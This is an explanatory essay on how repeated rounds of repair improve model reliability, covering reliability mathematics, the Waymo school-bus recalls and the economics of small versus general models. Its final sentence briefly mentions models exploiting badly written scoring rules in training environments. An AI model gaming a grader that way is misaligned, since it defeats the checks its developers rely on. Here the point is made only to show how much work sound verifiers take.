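How reliable a team can make a model by running more rounds of repair depends on how many kinds of failure there are, how often each one comes up and how much each repair fixes. In *Stop Reactively Patching Your Model Every Time*, Chang, Shen and colleagues (2026), who work mainly at NVIDIA, argue that developers should repair shared causes instead of single incidents. They also calculate the number of rounds needed in a simplified case.

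### Repairing one failure at a time

Suppose a model fails in M situations, all equally common. In each round, one of them comes up at random. If the model still fails there, the developers attempt a repair, which works with probability p.

Once the developers have fixed r situations, M − r remain, so the chance of fixing another one in the next round is p(M − r)/M. The average wait is the inverse of that chance, or M/(p(M − r)) rounds. Adding up the waits for all M situations gives:

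expected rounds = (M/p) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/M) = (M/p) × H(M)

The sum H(M) is called a harmonic number. It grows slowly, from 2.93 for M = 10 to 5.19 for M = 100 and 7.49 for M = 1,000.

With 1,000 situations and a 50% chance that a repair works, the developers need about 14,970 rounds. They fix the first 900 situations in about 4,600 rounds, but the last 100 take more than 10,000 because by then most rounds bring up something the model already handles. The last situation alone takes 2,000 rounds on average. Mathematicians call this the coupon collector's problem, after people who try to complete a set from random packets.

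### Repairing groups with a common cause

Now suppose the situations fall into K equal-sized groups, each with its own cause, and a successful repair fixes a whole group. The same reasoning gives (K/p) × H(K) rounds. Chang and colleagues assume repairing a group is harder than repairing one situation, so the table uses a lower chance of success for groups.

| Method, for 1,000 situations | Chance that a repair works | Expected rounds | Expected repair attempts |
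|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 50% | 14,970 | 2,000 |
| 100 groups of 10 | 10% | 5,190 | 1,000 |
| 10 groups of 100 | 10% | 290 | 100 |

The last column is smaller because developers attempt a repair only when the model fails. Each situation or group needs 1/p attempts on average. With 100 groups, developers save about two thirds of the rounds but only half of the attempts, and repairing a group of ten situations probably takes more work than repairing one. With 10 groups, they save a lot of both rounds and attempts.

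Group repair can fail very often and still need fewer rounds. With 100 groups, it only has to work 3.5% of the time.

The formulas also give the backlog, which is the number of situations in which developers have seen a failure but not yet fixed it. With one-at-a-time repair, the backlog peaks at about 250. With 100 groups, it peaks at about 70 if a third of the repairs work, but at about 230 if only 10% do. Grouping therefore does little to reduce the backlog unless repairs work reasonably often.

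Chang and colleagues illustrate the idea with two events involving Tesla cars. In 2023, a Tesla hit a parked fire truck in a fatal crash. In 2025, a Tesla knocked down child-sized dummies in a staged test with a parked school bus. They argue that both events belong to one group, public service vehicles stopped in traffic with people nearby, and that a repair aimed at the group would have covered the bus too. The two events are weak evidence for the idea, because Chang and colleagues only infer from the lack of later reports that Tesla repaired the fire truck case, and the two cars were apparently running different driver-assistance products, Autopilot and Full Self-Driving.

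### What the calculation leaves out

Some real situations are rarer than others. If a model fails in one that comes up once in a million rounds, and half of the repairs work, finding and repairing that failure takes two million rounds on average. Until then, the situation causes only one failure per million rounds. The time needed to fix everything is therefore a poor measure of reliability, unless the rare failures are also the dangerous ones.

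The calculation also assumes that repairs never break anything, although regressions are common after updates. If every two successful repairs break one situation the model used to handle, the team makes half as much progress per repair, and if every repair breaks one, the team makes no progress. Chang and colleagues acknowledge both assumptions and say they affect the two methods equally. That seems doubtful for regressions, since a repair meant to change the model's behaviour across a whole group may disturb more of what already worked.

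The largest assumption is that developers know the groups. Chang and colleagues propose drawing them from written requirements, such as a driver's handbook, and placing each failure on a map of those requirements. They list finding the requirements, representing them and matching failures to them as open problems. The calculation puts each situation in exactly one group, but a fire truck parked across a highway at night could belong under either "yield to public service vehicles" or "drive in low visibility".

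Bad groups can increase the number of rounds needed. If every group contains a single situation and the repairs still work only 10% of the time, the team needs about 74,850 rounds, five times as many as with ordinary repairs. Chang and colleagues write that the backlog would be no worse in this case, but under their formulas that is true only if both kinds of repair work equally often.

They also describe cases where reacting to incidents is enough:

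- The possible errors are few enough to list.
- The failures have no common causes.
- Repairing a cause is vastly harder than repairing an incident.
- The goal keeps changing. Whether a meme will spread, for example, depends on fashion, so users' reactions may be the best guide available.

An urgent failure also needs an immediate fix, whatever the team does about the cause later.

### Faults that almost never surface

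Software engineers faced these questions long before foundation models existed. Edward Adams studied faults in IBM's software in *Optimizing Preventive Service of Software Products* (1984). Many would each have appeared only once in thousands of years of use on one machine. Most of the benefit of repair came from removing a fairly small number of frequent faults, which users ran into early.

Adams also considered that fixes can introduce new faults. For code that had already seen some hundreds of months of use, Adams concluded that a typical customer would do better to fix most faults after running into them than to install every fix in advance. Few studies can support such a conclusion, because most fault records do not include how much people used the software. Jones (2020) explains in *What do we know about software reliability?* that Adams had usage data because IBM charged customers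 by machine usage.

A rare fault matters more when many people run the same program. A fault that occurs once in 5,000 years on one machine will occur about once a year across 5,000 machines. A foundation model that fails on one in a million requests will fail about once a day if it receives a million requests a day.

Bishop and Bloomfield (1996), in *A conservative theory for long-term reliability-growth prediction*, found a limit on how much trouble the remaining faults can cause. Suppose a fault causes failures at an average rate λ, and developers remove it the first time it does so. The chance that it is still there after time t is e^(−λt), so the failure rate to expect from it is:

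λ × e^(−λt)

A frequent fault has probably gone by time t, and a very rare one adds little. The worst case is in between, at λ = 1/t, where the fault contributes 1/(e·t). (The number e is about 2.718.) For a program that started with N faults, the limit is therefore:

expected failure rate after time t ≤ N/(e·t)

After 10,000 hours of use and repair, a program that started with 100 faults should fail no more than once every 272 hours on average, and after 100,000 hours, no more than once every 2,720 hours. To calculate this limit, developers need to know only roughly how many faults there were at the start, not how often each one causes a failure. A particular program can still fail more often, because the limit applies to the average over many such programs.

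*Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 2002) allows for imperfect repair. If each fault causes d failures before developers remove it, the limit rises to N·d/(e·t).

Bishop (2002) showed that the limit also holds when t counts tests instead of hours, so we can apply it to the 1,000 situations above. If half of the repairs work, d is 2, and after 10,000 rounds the model could still fail in up to 7.4% of rounds. If the situations were equally common, it would fail in only 0.7%. Assuming equal frequency can therefore make a model look ten times as reliable as it would be in the worst case. Real programs probably fall between the two. In *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, Bishop and Bloomfield derive a less pessimistic limit from research suggesting that the failure rates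 of faults follow a log-normal distribution, which has many small values and a few large ones.

### Why testing cannot prove extreme reliability

For life-critical systems such as aircraft controls, engineers have asked for a chance of failure as low as one in a billion over a ten-hour flight. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test for this. A system that just met the requirement would run for more than a million years, on average, before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

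They then asked whether repairing faults along the way would shorten the test. They took data from an experiment on six programs and fitted a line to the fall in each program's failure rate. In one program, the chance of failure per input was 98% after the first repair and 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, developers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the requirement. At ten inputs a second, finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs, this time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

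Faster testing helps, but finding the last fault in a system that receives one input a minute would still take between 19 and 66 years, even if the system ran a thousand times faster in testing.

The 3/n rule for clean test results leads to the same difficulty, since a team would need about three billion clean probes to show that a model fails less than once in a billion requests. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the reliability levels that anyone can scientifically justify "relatively modest", and Ladkin (2005) recommends dropping claims of extremely low failure rates that nobody can demonstrate.

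### What carries over to a retrained model

The limit N/(e·t) depends on assumptions that fit ordinary software better than a neural network.

| Assumption | Ordinary software | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| A repair removes the fault | Usually true once programmers find the faulty lines | Training may only make the failure rarer, and a later round may bring it back |
| A repair leaves everything else alone | Often true, though some fixes add faults | Often false, because the same parameters serve many tasks |
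| Developers notice every failure | Plausible for crashes | Doubtful for wrong answers that look right |
| The mix of inputs stays the same | Depends on the users | Depends on the users, who may try new tasks as the model improves |
| Developers can estimate the number of faults | Established estimation methods exist | No comparable method, and in open-ended use there may be no fixed number |

The broad pattern probably still applies, since a team that looks at failures in real use tends to find the frequent ones first. But N/(e·t) is not a guarantee for a retrained model.

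Butler and Finelli's argument carries over much better. They treat the program as a black box and assume only that its chance of failure per input stays constant, which is reasonable for one checkpoint and a stable mix of requests. After retraining, the count of tests has to start again, because tests that the old checkpoint passed are evidence about the new one only to the extent that the two behave alike.

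A team can handle a change in the mix of requests more easily if it knows what the new mix will be. Bishop and Povyakalo, in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, show how to calculate a limit on the failure rate when real use differs from the tests.

### A shorter list of failures within one use

The theory so far suggests a long and perhaps endless list of rare failures. Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026) accept this in *The Architecture of Errors* for a language model that anyone can use for anything. If failures keep appearing that no earlier repair covers, no finite set of repairs can guarantee a low error rate on every kind of failure. The average error rate could still be low, because the uncovered kinds might be so rare that together they add little to it.

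"Building, Testing and Repairing Foundation Models in Rounds: How Blind Spots Are Found and Fixed" argues that repeated repair can make a model more reliable within one bounded use, such as reviewing contracts from a single jurisdiction, than across broader uses. For a use to be bounded, its kinds of input, formats, users, reference documents, rules, task lengths and standards of acceptance must stay fixed over a set period. If one of these changes enough, new failures can appear, so repairs made for contracts from one country may fall short on contracts from several.

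Their evidence comes from earlier catalogues of errors. One sorted the failures of 83 models on 35 datasets into 17 categories, a few of which were much more common than the rest. In another, two types of error accounted for 86.35% of the failures of 14 models on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems.

The HumanEval figure is less impressive than it looks, because one of the two types is "AssertionError", which Python reports when a check in the test fails. This usually means only that the program gave a wrong answer, which can have many causes. The experiments of Jiang and colleagues on company documents suggested that the same symptom can need different repairs. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that researchers chose their category labels, and that nobody has measured how well such labels match the underlying faults.

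There is better evidence that one repair can remove a whole kind of error. In one study, letting a model run Python code raised its score on arithmetic problems with large numbers from 20.1% to 61.5%, and the remaining errors came mostly from misunderstanding the question. Using software to block every token that would break a required format eliminates format errors. Both repairs are made outside the model, so they also avoid the regressions that retraining can cause.

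To estimate how many repairs a team needs, Arbuzov and colleagues rank the C kinds of failure from most to least common. They assume that repairing the top m kinds removes this share of the errors:

ln m / ln C

With 17 kinds, repairing the top five removes 57% of the errors and repairing the top ten removes 81%. To cut the error rate from e to a target ε, the team needs to repair at least this many kinds:

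m = C^(1 − ε/e)

If a model gets 10% of its difficult decisions wrong, repairing five of the 17 kinds is enough to lower the error rate to 5%. Lowering it to 1% requires repairing 13 kinds.

Finding rarer kinds of failure also gets harder. Arbuzov and colleagues assume that the number of known kinds grows with the logarithm of the number of failures examined. At the rate they use for planning, finding five more kinds requires examining about 15 times as many failures, and finding ten more requires about 220 times as many. They suggest about 50 repairs as a starting budget for one use.

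These formulas are useful for planning, but they are not established laws. The catalogues cover mostly short tasks, and Arbuzov and colleagues say their approach is untested on agents and very long conversations. The most direct test would count how many kinds of failure are found in one fixed use as more failures are examined. Nobody has yet published this test, but a team can run it on its own logs. If each new batch of failures still contains several unfamiliar kinds, the team's list of kinds is not close to complete.

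### How errors add up over many steps

Long tasks need much greater reliability at each step than short ones. If a model makes an error with probability e at each step, and any error ruins the result, its chance of completing n steps is:

(1 − e)ⁿ

A model that gets 99% of steps right will complete a 100-step task only 37% of the time. To complete 99% of such tasks, it has to get 99.99% of the steps right.

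Arbuzov and colleagues object that errors are not spread evenly. They cite research in which only 5–10% of tokens depended on distant parts of the text, and they expect most errors to occur at a few of these tokens. Concentrating the errors does not by itself improve the odds of success. If ten of the 100 steps fail 10% of the time and the other 90 never fail, the chance of success is 35%, slightly lower than before.

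When errors are concentrated, a team also has fewer steps to repair. Halving the failure rate on just those ten raises the chance of success to 60%. Success rates may fall less on longer tasks, too, if the added steps include few difficult ones. If a 200-step task has 12 difficult steps instead of ten, the model completes it 28% of the time, compared with 13% if errors were spread evenly at 1% per step.

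Some of the evidence that errors don't compound at a steady rate is weak. Arbuzov and colleagues note that DeepSeek-R1 still solved more than 10% of problems requiring 130 operations, and say it would have solved almost none if errors compounded steadily. But a steady error rate of 1.8% per operation would give about 10%. Arbuzov and colleagues also accept that tasks remain hard when the number of difficult decisions grows with the length of the task, as it may for agents.

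Repairing only a few kinds of error is also less likely to be enough when a task has many decisions, because the chances of error compound. Suppose a task has ten difficult decisions, each with a 10% chance of error, and the errors fall into the same 17 kinds. By the formula above, developers must repair 15 kinds for the model to complete 95% of the tasks, and all 17 for it to complete 99%.

An agent can complete long tasks more reliably if it recovers from its errors. If it notices and corrects 90% of them, a 1% error rate per step is effectively 0.1%, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. Zhu and colleagues observed that reinforcement learning improved recovery. Such training can therefore help more on long tasks than a slightly better success rate at each step. Recovery cannot help when a step is impossible to undo, such as driving through a closed lane.

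### Driverless cars and the school bus

Driverless cars are a good test of these ideas, because regulators and local authorities record some failures independently of the developer. Waymo, owned by Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several US cities. In October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, began investigating reports that Waymo's cars had passed school buses stopped with their red lights flashing.

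On November 5, Waymo told Austin ISD, the school district in Austin, Texas, that it had updated its software to deal with this. A letter from the district lists five violations after that date. In one, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. By late November, the district had documented 19 cases, according to *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from NHTSA to Waymo.

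Waymo reported that the fix had reached every affected car by November 17, and it filed a formal recall in December. This kind of recall is a software update that doesn't require cars to return to a workshop. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) puts the number of cars at 3,067. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo believed its recent fixes were sufficient and declined the district's request to suspend service at school times.

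The violations continued. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a review of 2,895 cars to determine whether the fix was adequate. It said most of the incidents it knew of happened after Waymo completed the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

The fix did not remove the fault, but it may have made it rarer. The period after the update was much longer than the part of the school year before it, so most incidents could fall after the update even if the fix partly worked. The public figures are not enough to compare the rates before and after. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*, on the website Bot Mutiny (2026). NHTSA has not yet reached a finding.

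The cause of a failure can lie outside the driving software. On January 12, 2026, for example, a Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped for a school bus, then asked a remote assistant, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, a person in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. More training on pictures of school buses might have made the question unnecessary, but so might a rule that the car must wait whenever it sees a stop arm. The NTSB, which investigates transport accidents, has not yet determined the probable cause.

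### Closed roads and the injury record

Waymo's later recalls resemble the related situations in NVIDIA's calculation. In June 2026, the company recalled nearly 3,900 cars after some drove past ramp-closure signs and into freeway construction zones in Arizona and California (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). In November, it recalled all 4,488 of its cars because they could enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

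A driver would see both as cases of noticing that a road is closed, but the software may have failed for different reasons, and the public reports do not show whether it did. If the cause was the same, the June repair was too narrow. If the causes were different, grouping the failures by how they look to people would have misled the engineers.

Waymo filed a second recall in November, for intersections where police direct traffic by hand. One of its cars had followed an officer's directions, then had a collision after something briefly blocked the officer from view. Waymo had finished the update for this recall on November 6 but was still working on a remedy for the closed lanes, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

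Meanwhile, California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways, and the company stopped using freeways across the country. In Arbuzov and colleagues' terms, this made the use smaller, which removes freeway failures at once without repairing the model. The Austin school district had similarly asked for the cars to be kept off the road at school times. Restricting use is often the quickest protection while developers look for a cause, but customers lose part of the service.

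Waymo's overall record may be much better than this list of failures suggests. The company says its technology does better than comparable human drivers and drastically reduces crashes that cause injuries, according to Claims Journal. Waymo made the comparison itself, and the result depends on how closely the human drivers' routes and conditions match those of its cars. But in January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, leaving her with minor injuries, Education Week (2026) reported.

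The injury rate mostly reflects everyday driving, which provides plenty of failures to learn from. Stopped school buses and closed lanes make up a tiny share of the miles, so a car can handle them badly without raising the overall rate much. Even a very long record would not show that a particular kind of accident is extremely rare. By the 3/n rule, 300 million miles without such an accident would rule out only rates above one in 100 million miles, and only if the software and roads had stayed the same throughout.

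## What the cycle means for small models designed by experts

A company that needs a model for one fixed use may not need a foundation model, since a smaller model that does only that job might cost less and be just as reliable. Whether repeated repair of foundation models will make small models unnecessary depends on the kind of small model.

### Three kinds of specialised model

People use "small" or "specialised" for at least three kinds of model:

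- **Expert-designed models.** Specialists choose the structure, inputs or training data to suit one domain. RFdiffusion, for example, designs the three-dimensional shapes of proteins.
- **Small general models tuned for one job.** A team takes a small language model that can already read and write, and trains it further on a task such as sorting insurance claims.
- **Distilled models.** A small model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger one.

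These kinds overlap. The 36-billion-parameter model in the *K2-Horizon* family is a small general model, but it got most of its fine-tuning examples from two larger models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3. Expert-designed models can also be large, such as BloombergGPT, a language model for finance with about 50 billion parameters.

Progress in foundation models threatens expert-designed models more than small general models, which can use the same training data and repair methods as large ones. A distilled model can also be retrained whenever its teacher improves, with less compute than it takes to retrain the teacher.

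### Why general models may win

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made the best-known argument against expert design in a 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*. Researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision had repeatedly built human knowledge into their systems. This helped at first, but general methods that used more computation eventually did better.

Repair costs are another reason to favour general models, because many customers can share them. If a repair costs $100,000 and a general model has 1,000 business customers, each customer's share is $100, while a company that owns a specialised model pays the whole amount. General models also benefit from work in other domains. K2-Horizon, for example, improved on terminal tasks after reinforcement learning that included no terminal tasks.

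The financial data company Bloomberg presented its model in *BloombergGPT* (2023). According to *FinGPT* (2023), which describes a rival project, the model did much better than existing models on financial tasks. But FinGPT's developers estimated that training it took 650,000 GPU-hours and cost $2.67 million, and they warned that a financial model quickly goes out of date. Retraining every quarter at that price would cost about $10.7 million a year. Bloomberg also had to test much more than financial skills. *A Comprehensive Survey on Integrating Large Language Models with Knowledge-Based Methods* (2025) counts five public financial tests, 12 internal ones and 42 tests of general language ability.

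Medicine provides a more direct comparison. Researchers gave GPT-4, a general model, medical exam questions without any extra medical training. Their method, Medprompt, has three parts, which *From Medprompt to o1* (2024) describes:

1. For each question, software finds similar questions that already have answers and puts them in the prompt.
2. The prompt includes step-by-step reasoning that GPT-4 wrote for those examples.
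3. GPT-4 answers several times with the options in different orders, and software combines the answers.

*Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023) reports that GPT-4 with Medprompt made 27% fewer errors than the best specialised model on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and was the first to score above 90%. If GPT-4's error rate was just under 10%, the specialised model's was about 13.5%. GPT-4 with Medprompt also achieved the best reported results at the time on all nine tests in a medical collection, with about a tenth as many model calls as the specialised Med-PaLM 2 needed. Medprompt needed no new material from medical experts, although it relied on exam questions with known answers. The tests measured exam performance, which is only a small part of what doctors do.

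A comparison from March 2026 favours general models by a much wider margin. In *Intern-S1-Pro*, Zou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared a trillion-parameter scientific model with a biology model trained on the same biological information. The larger model scored 78.14 against 2.57 on predicting how brightly proteins glow, and 72.70 against 19.79 on identifying what enzymes do. But the researchers had rewritten the larger model's training text to make it more fluent, so its size and general training may not explain the whole difference. The score of 2.57 also suggests that the biology model had barely learned the task, which makes it a weak baseline.

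Shared repairs help a company only if the general model's developer makes the ones it needs. The developer may never see a fault that affects one factory, or may lack the private data needed to fix it. A company that relies on somebody else's model also has less control over updates, and a repair made for other customers may break something the company depends on.

### Why small models may survive

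Raffel (2026), in *When will language models be good enough?*, suggests that language models may follow the path of airliners, which still fly at about the speed of the 1960s Boeing 747 because supersonic flight costs too much for the time it saves. Raffel cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the cost of training leading models grows about fivefold a year, while the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halves every eight months. At that rate, a model good enough for a fixed task would need an eighth as much computation two years later.

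Raffel helped develop SmolLM2, a family of small models, and so has an interest in this conclusion. The same trend makes general models cheaper, so a specialised model that saves money today may save less next year. But the argument is good for tasks that stay the same. If a large model could sort a company's invoices well enough two years ago, a small one may be able to do it now.

*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) applies this argument to agents. An agent may call a language model hundreds of times for narrow jobs, such as filling in the settings for a software tool in one exact format. The paper estimates that serving a model with 7 billion parameters costs 10 to 30 times less than serving one with 70 to 175 billion. Tuning the small model takes a few GPU-hours, so a team can fix a fault overnight. The paper gives a procedure for replacing the large model:

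1. Record the agent's calls and the answers.
2. Remove private information and bad examples. Between 10,000 and 100,000 examples are usually enough.
3. Group the calls into recurring tasks.
4. Choose a small model for each task.
5. Fine-tune it on the recorded examples, if useful by having it imitate the large model.
6. Retrain it from time to time on new data.

The procedure is a small version of the repair cycle, and here too the small model may learn its teacher's errors.

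The paper's contact address is at NVIDIA, which sells AI processors and supplied two of the model families cited as evidence. The paper states that the views are the authors' own, and it takes two objections seriously. The first is that larger models of the same generation understand language better. The paper replies that developers can tune a small model for the task and divide complicated work into simple steps. The second is that a central service can keep its processors busy, while a company's own server may sit idle and still need staff. The paper accepts that this could cancel the savings and leaves the question open.

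Developers can also use small and large models together. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025) recommends small models for most calls and large ones for the hardest. Suppose a small model processes every request at 0.1 cents each, and a large model redoes a tenth of them at 1 cent each. The average cost is 0.2 cents per request, a fifth of the cost of using the large model alone. But the system has to recognise which requests need the large model, and it will miss those in the small model's blind spots if the small model assigns high confidence to its wrong answers.

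### Small models inside ordinary software

Explosion, the company behind the language-processing library spaCy, takes the idea further in *Against LLM maximalism*. Suppose a company wants to find every mention of its products on social media, summarise the comments and show some of the original sentences. If it uses separate prompts for the summary and the sentences, the two prompts may find different mentions. Explosion recommends using a small model to find the mentions, ordinary code to extract the sentences, and a large model only for the summary. Developers can then test each part separately and change one without rewriting the others.

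The essay also claims that for tasks with a definite right answer, a few hundred labelled examples are usually enough for a small model to beat a large one. This claim dates from the time of GPT-3.5, so a team should test it again before relying on it. Explosion also has a commercial interest in the claim, because its spaCy library is a tool for building such systems. The argument for separate parts has held up better, because a model that can only choose from a fixed list of labels will never return an unreadable answer, although it may still choose the wrong label.

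*Position* (Singh, Bastos and Mulang', 2026) makes a similar case for business tasks. In its proposed design, a small model picks out the important details from a message, a database supplies the facts, and an ordinary program applies the rules. The paper opposes both using a large model directly and distilling it into a small one that has to remember all the facts and rules. Microsoft Research lists the paper on its website, but only Bastos works at Microsoft. Singh works at Eka Labs AI, and Mulang' works at SAP, which sells business software.

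A model provably cannot avoid errors if the right answer depends on information it doesn't have. Suppose 30% of a company's customers have a special contract, and nothing in their emails shows which ones. A model that sees only the emails can do no better than assume an ordinary contract, and it will be wrong 30% of the time when the contract matters. If a small model instead identifies the customer correctly in 98% of cases, and a program then looks up the contract, the error rate is at most 2%, provided the database and the rules are correct.

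A large model with access to the same database would also avoid the 30% error rate, so the proof does not show that a small model is better. Singh and colleagues instead argue for the small model on cost. The database and the program handle everything except reading the messages, and they expect a small model to be good enough at that. Their support for this is mostly theoretical, so a company would need to compare the two models on its own messages.

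Privacy is another reason to choose a small model, because a company can run it on its own computers and keep customer data there. K2-Horizon's largest model takes up 758 gigabytes, the 36-billion-parameter model 75, and the 3.7-billion-parameter model 10. The K2 Team designed its smallest model, with 0.9 billion parameters, for phones.

### How a small general model compares

The K2 Team compared its 36-billion-parameter model with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The K2 model uses about 4 billion of its parameters for each token, which reduces computation, but a computer still has to store all 36 billion. OpenAI has not published Luna's size. Luna ran at its medium setting, which limits how much it reasons before answering.

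| Test | K2-Horizon 36B | GPT-5.6 Luna (medium) |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (computer tasks) | 58.6 | 53.2 |
| τ³-Banking (banking tasks with tools) | 26.8 | 17.7 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 38.9 | 45.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 25.2 | 25.8 |
| AA-LCR (reasoning over long documents) | 66.3 | 72.0 |
| AA-Omniscience (factual accuracy) | 18.8 | 40.7 |
| AA-Omniscience (avoiding invented answers) | 69.2 | 9.1 |

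The small model was better at the two agent tasks but had far less factual knowledge. It was also much more likely to decline a question than to invent an answer. This may suit an agent that can look facts up, but it would be a poor fit for somebody who wants a model to answer questions from memory.

Luna's reasoning setting made a large difference to its scores. At its maximum setting, Luna scored 80.9 on Terminal-Bench and 31.1 on the banking tasks, well ahead of the small model on the first and slightly ahead on the second. But another small model, Qwen3.8 27B, scored 79.8 and 48.0 at a high reasoning setting. A company choosing between models should therefore compare what each can do for the same cost and waiting time.

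Size does not fully explain the gap in knowledge. K2-Horizon's largest model has about ten times as many parameters as the 36-billion-parameter one, yet it scored 23.0 for factual accuracy, while Muse Glimmer, with 30 billion parameters, scored 27.0. Differences in training probably matter too.

These results are evidence for small general models, including distilled ones, but not for expert-designed models, because neither K2-Horizon nor Qwen3.8 was built around the structure of a single field such as banking.

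### General models in protein design

Protein design is a more direct test of expert-designed models. In November 2026, OpenAI published *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, which describes general models that design proteins by reasoning and writing code. OpenAI had earlier built a specialised protein model, GPT-4b micro.

In the first laboratory experiment, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to attach to five target proteins. Specialised models then supplied each protein's sequence of amino acids, the chemical units that form it, and chose which candidates to test. Of 322 candidates, 35 (10.9%) attached to their targets. The original RFdiffusion paper reported 19%, according to *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

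Those two rates come from different experiments, so they do not show how the models would compare on the same targets. The choice of target can matter a great deal. The Japanese site oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026) reports 18, 8, 5, 3 and 1 successes per target, so more than half came from a single target.

A second experiment gave the models a simpler task by starting from existing antibodies and antibody fragments. The models redesigned the target-binding parts of six small antibody fragments, and 128 of the 182 new sequences worked. In another test, 179 of 272 redesigned pieces of medical antibodies still attached to their targets.

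In computer tests, the general models sometimes did better than specialised ones. An unreleased OpenAI model met the requirements in 43.7% of its attempts to build a protein around a given structure, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion on the same task. On predicting how small molecules fit into proteins, GPT-6.2 scored 93%, while the specialised DiffDock-L scored 50%.

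Such scores may not carry over to the laboratory. When discussing its specialised model in *accelerating life sciences research with retro biosciences*, OpenAI said that computer tests of protein models are often of limited value. OpenAI also warns that GPT-6 may have memorised parts of some benchmarks, and that the models are still weak at predicting a protein's full structure from its sequence. Attaching to a target is only an early step towards a medicine, which must also be safe and effective.

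General models have therefore taken over part of the design work, but the laboratory experiment still needed specialised models for sequences and screening. If general models learn those steps too, there will be much less reason to use separate specialised models.

### Specialised models in hurricane forecasting

Google DeepMind's model, built for weather, is on average as accurate at forecasting hurricanes three days ahead as earlier models were two days ahead, according to eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). Dan Brown of the US National Hurricane Center named it and the center's own HCCA model as two of the best aids for predicting a storm's path and strength.

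When Hurricane Isaias formed in October 2026, conventional models first predicted that it would head towards southeastern Louisiana. Meszaros (2026) reports in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* that DeepMind's model correctly predicted the western Florida Panhandle from the beginning. A correct forecast for one storm could be luck, so the average gain in accuracy is better evidence.

DeepMind's model also supports part of the case for generality, because DeepMind uses the same model for hurricanes and everyday weather. It is more specialised than a chatbot but more general than a model that predicts only storms. It still depends on expert-designed software, because physics-based models produced the baseline that the AI models learned from.

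These comparisons included only forecasts from weather models, so they cannot show whether a general language model would do worse. But language models are usually trained mostly on text, and weather forecasting depends on measurements of the atmosphere. Expert-designed models are likely to last longest in fields like this, where the important data are not text and specialists have spent decades collecting them.

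### When a specialised model pays for itself

A specialised model can be cheaper per request and still cost more overall. Singh and colleagues give a formula for the number of requests at which it pays for itself. In simplified form:

break-even requests = extra fixed cost / (saving per request + cost of an error × reduction in error rate)

Suppose a company pays 1 cent per email to sort customer emails with a general model. A small model would cost a tenth as much, or 0.1 cents per email, which matches the low end of the savings estimated in the NVIDIA-linked paper. Building it would cost $60,000, mostly for labelled examples and testing. Maintaining it would cost $40,000 a year more than maintaining the general model's prompts. These prices are invented, and real ones vary widely.

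The small model costs $140,000 more in fixed costs over two years but saves 0.9 cents per email. If both models are equally accurate, it breaks even after about 15.6 million emails, or 21,300 a day over the two years. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Emails a day needed to break even |
|---|---|
| As above | 21,300 |
| The small model needs its own server at $2 an hour, instead of costing 0.1 cents per email | 24,000 |
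| The general model's price halves after a year | 29,500 |
| The small model makes 0.2 percentage points fewer errors, and each error costs $2 | 14,800 |
| The small model makes 0.2 points more errors, and each costs $2 | 38,400 |
| The small model makes 0.5 points more errors, and each costs $2 | Never breaks even |

A company that handles 2,000 emails a day would save about $13,000 on calls over two years by using the small model, far less than the model costs to build. It should use the general model unless privacy or speed requirements rule that out.

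Small differences in accuracy matter more here than the cost of a server, and they are hard to measure. Suppose one model is right and the other wrong on 2% of emails. By the formula for paired tests, the company would need about 13,500 labelled emails to rule out a loss of more than 0.2 percentage points, even if the two models had identical scores. A test set that large is easier to collect for a bounded task.

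Singh and colleagues also recommend their design when rules change often, since it keeps the rules outside the model. A small model that learned the rules in training would need retraining after each change, which would raise upkeep costs and make it harder to break even. They recommend a general model for open-ended writing, experiments and tasks with few requests.

### From designing models to writing tests

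If general models keep learning skills that once needed a separate model, experts may spend less time designing models and more time writing tests, training tasks and verifiers. For the company's assistant, a compliance officer can write difficult cases about suppliers, decide the right answers and check whether the verifier accepts a bad argument, all without knowing how to build a language model.

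This would extend the shift that Ré and Arora described, from designing a model's inputs to choosing its training data. Experts would also supply the scoring rules. The 305 fixes that Zarov and colleagues made to their training environments show how much work it can take to write scoring rules that a model cannot exploit.

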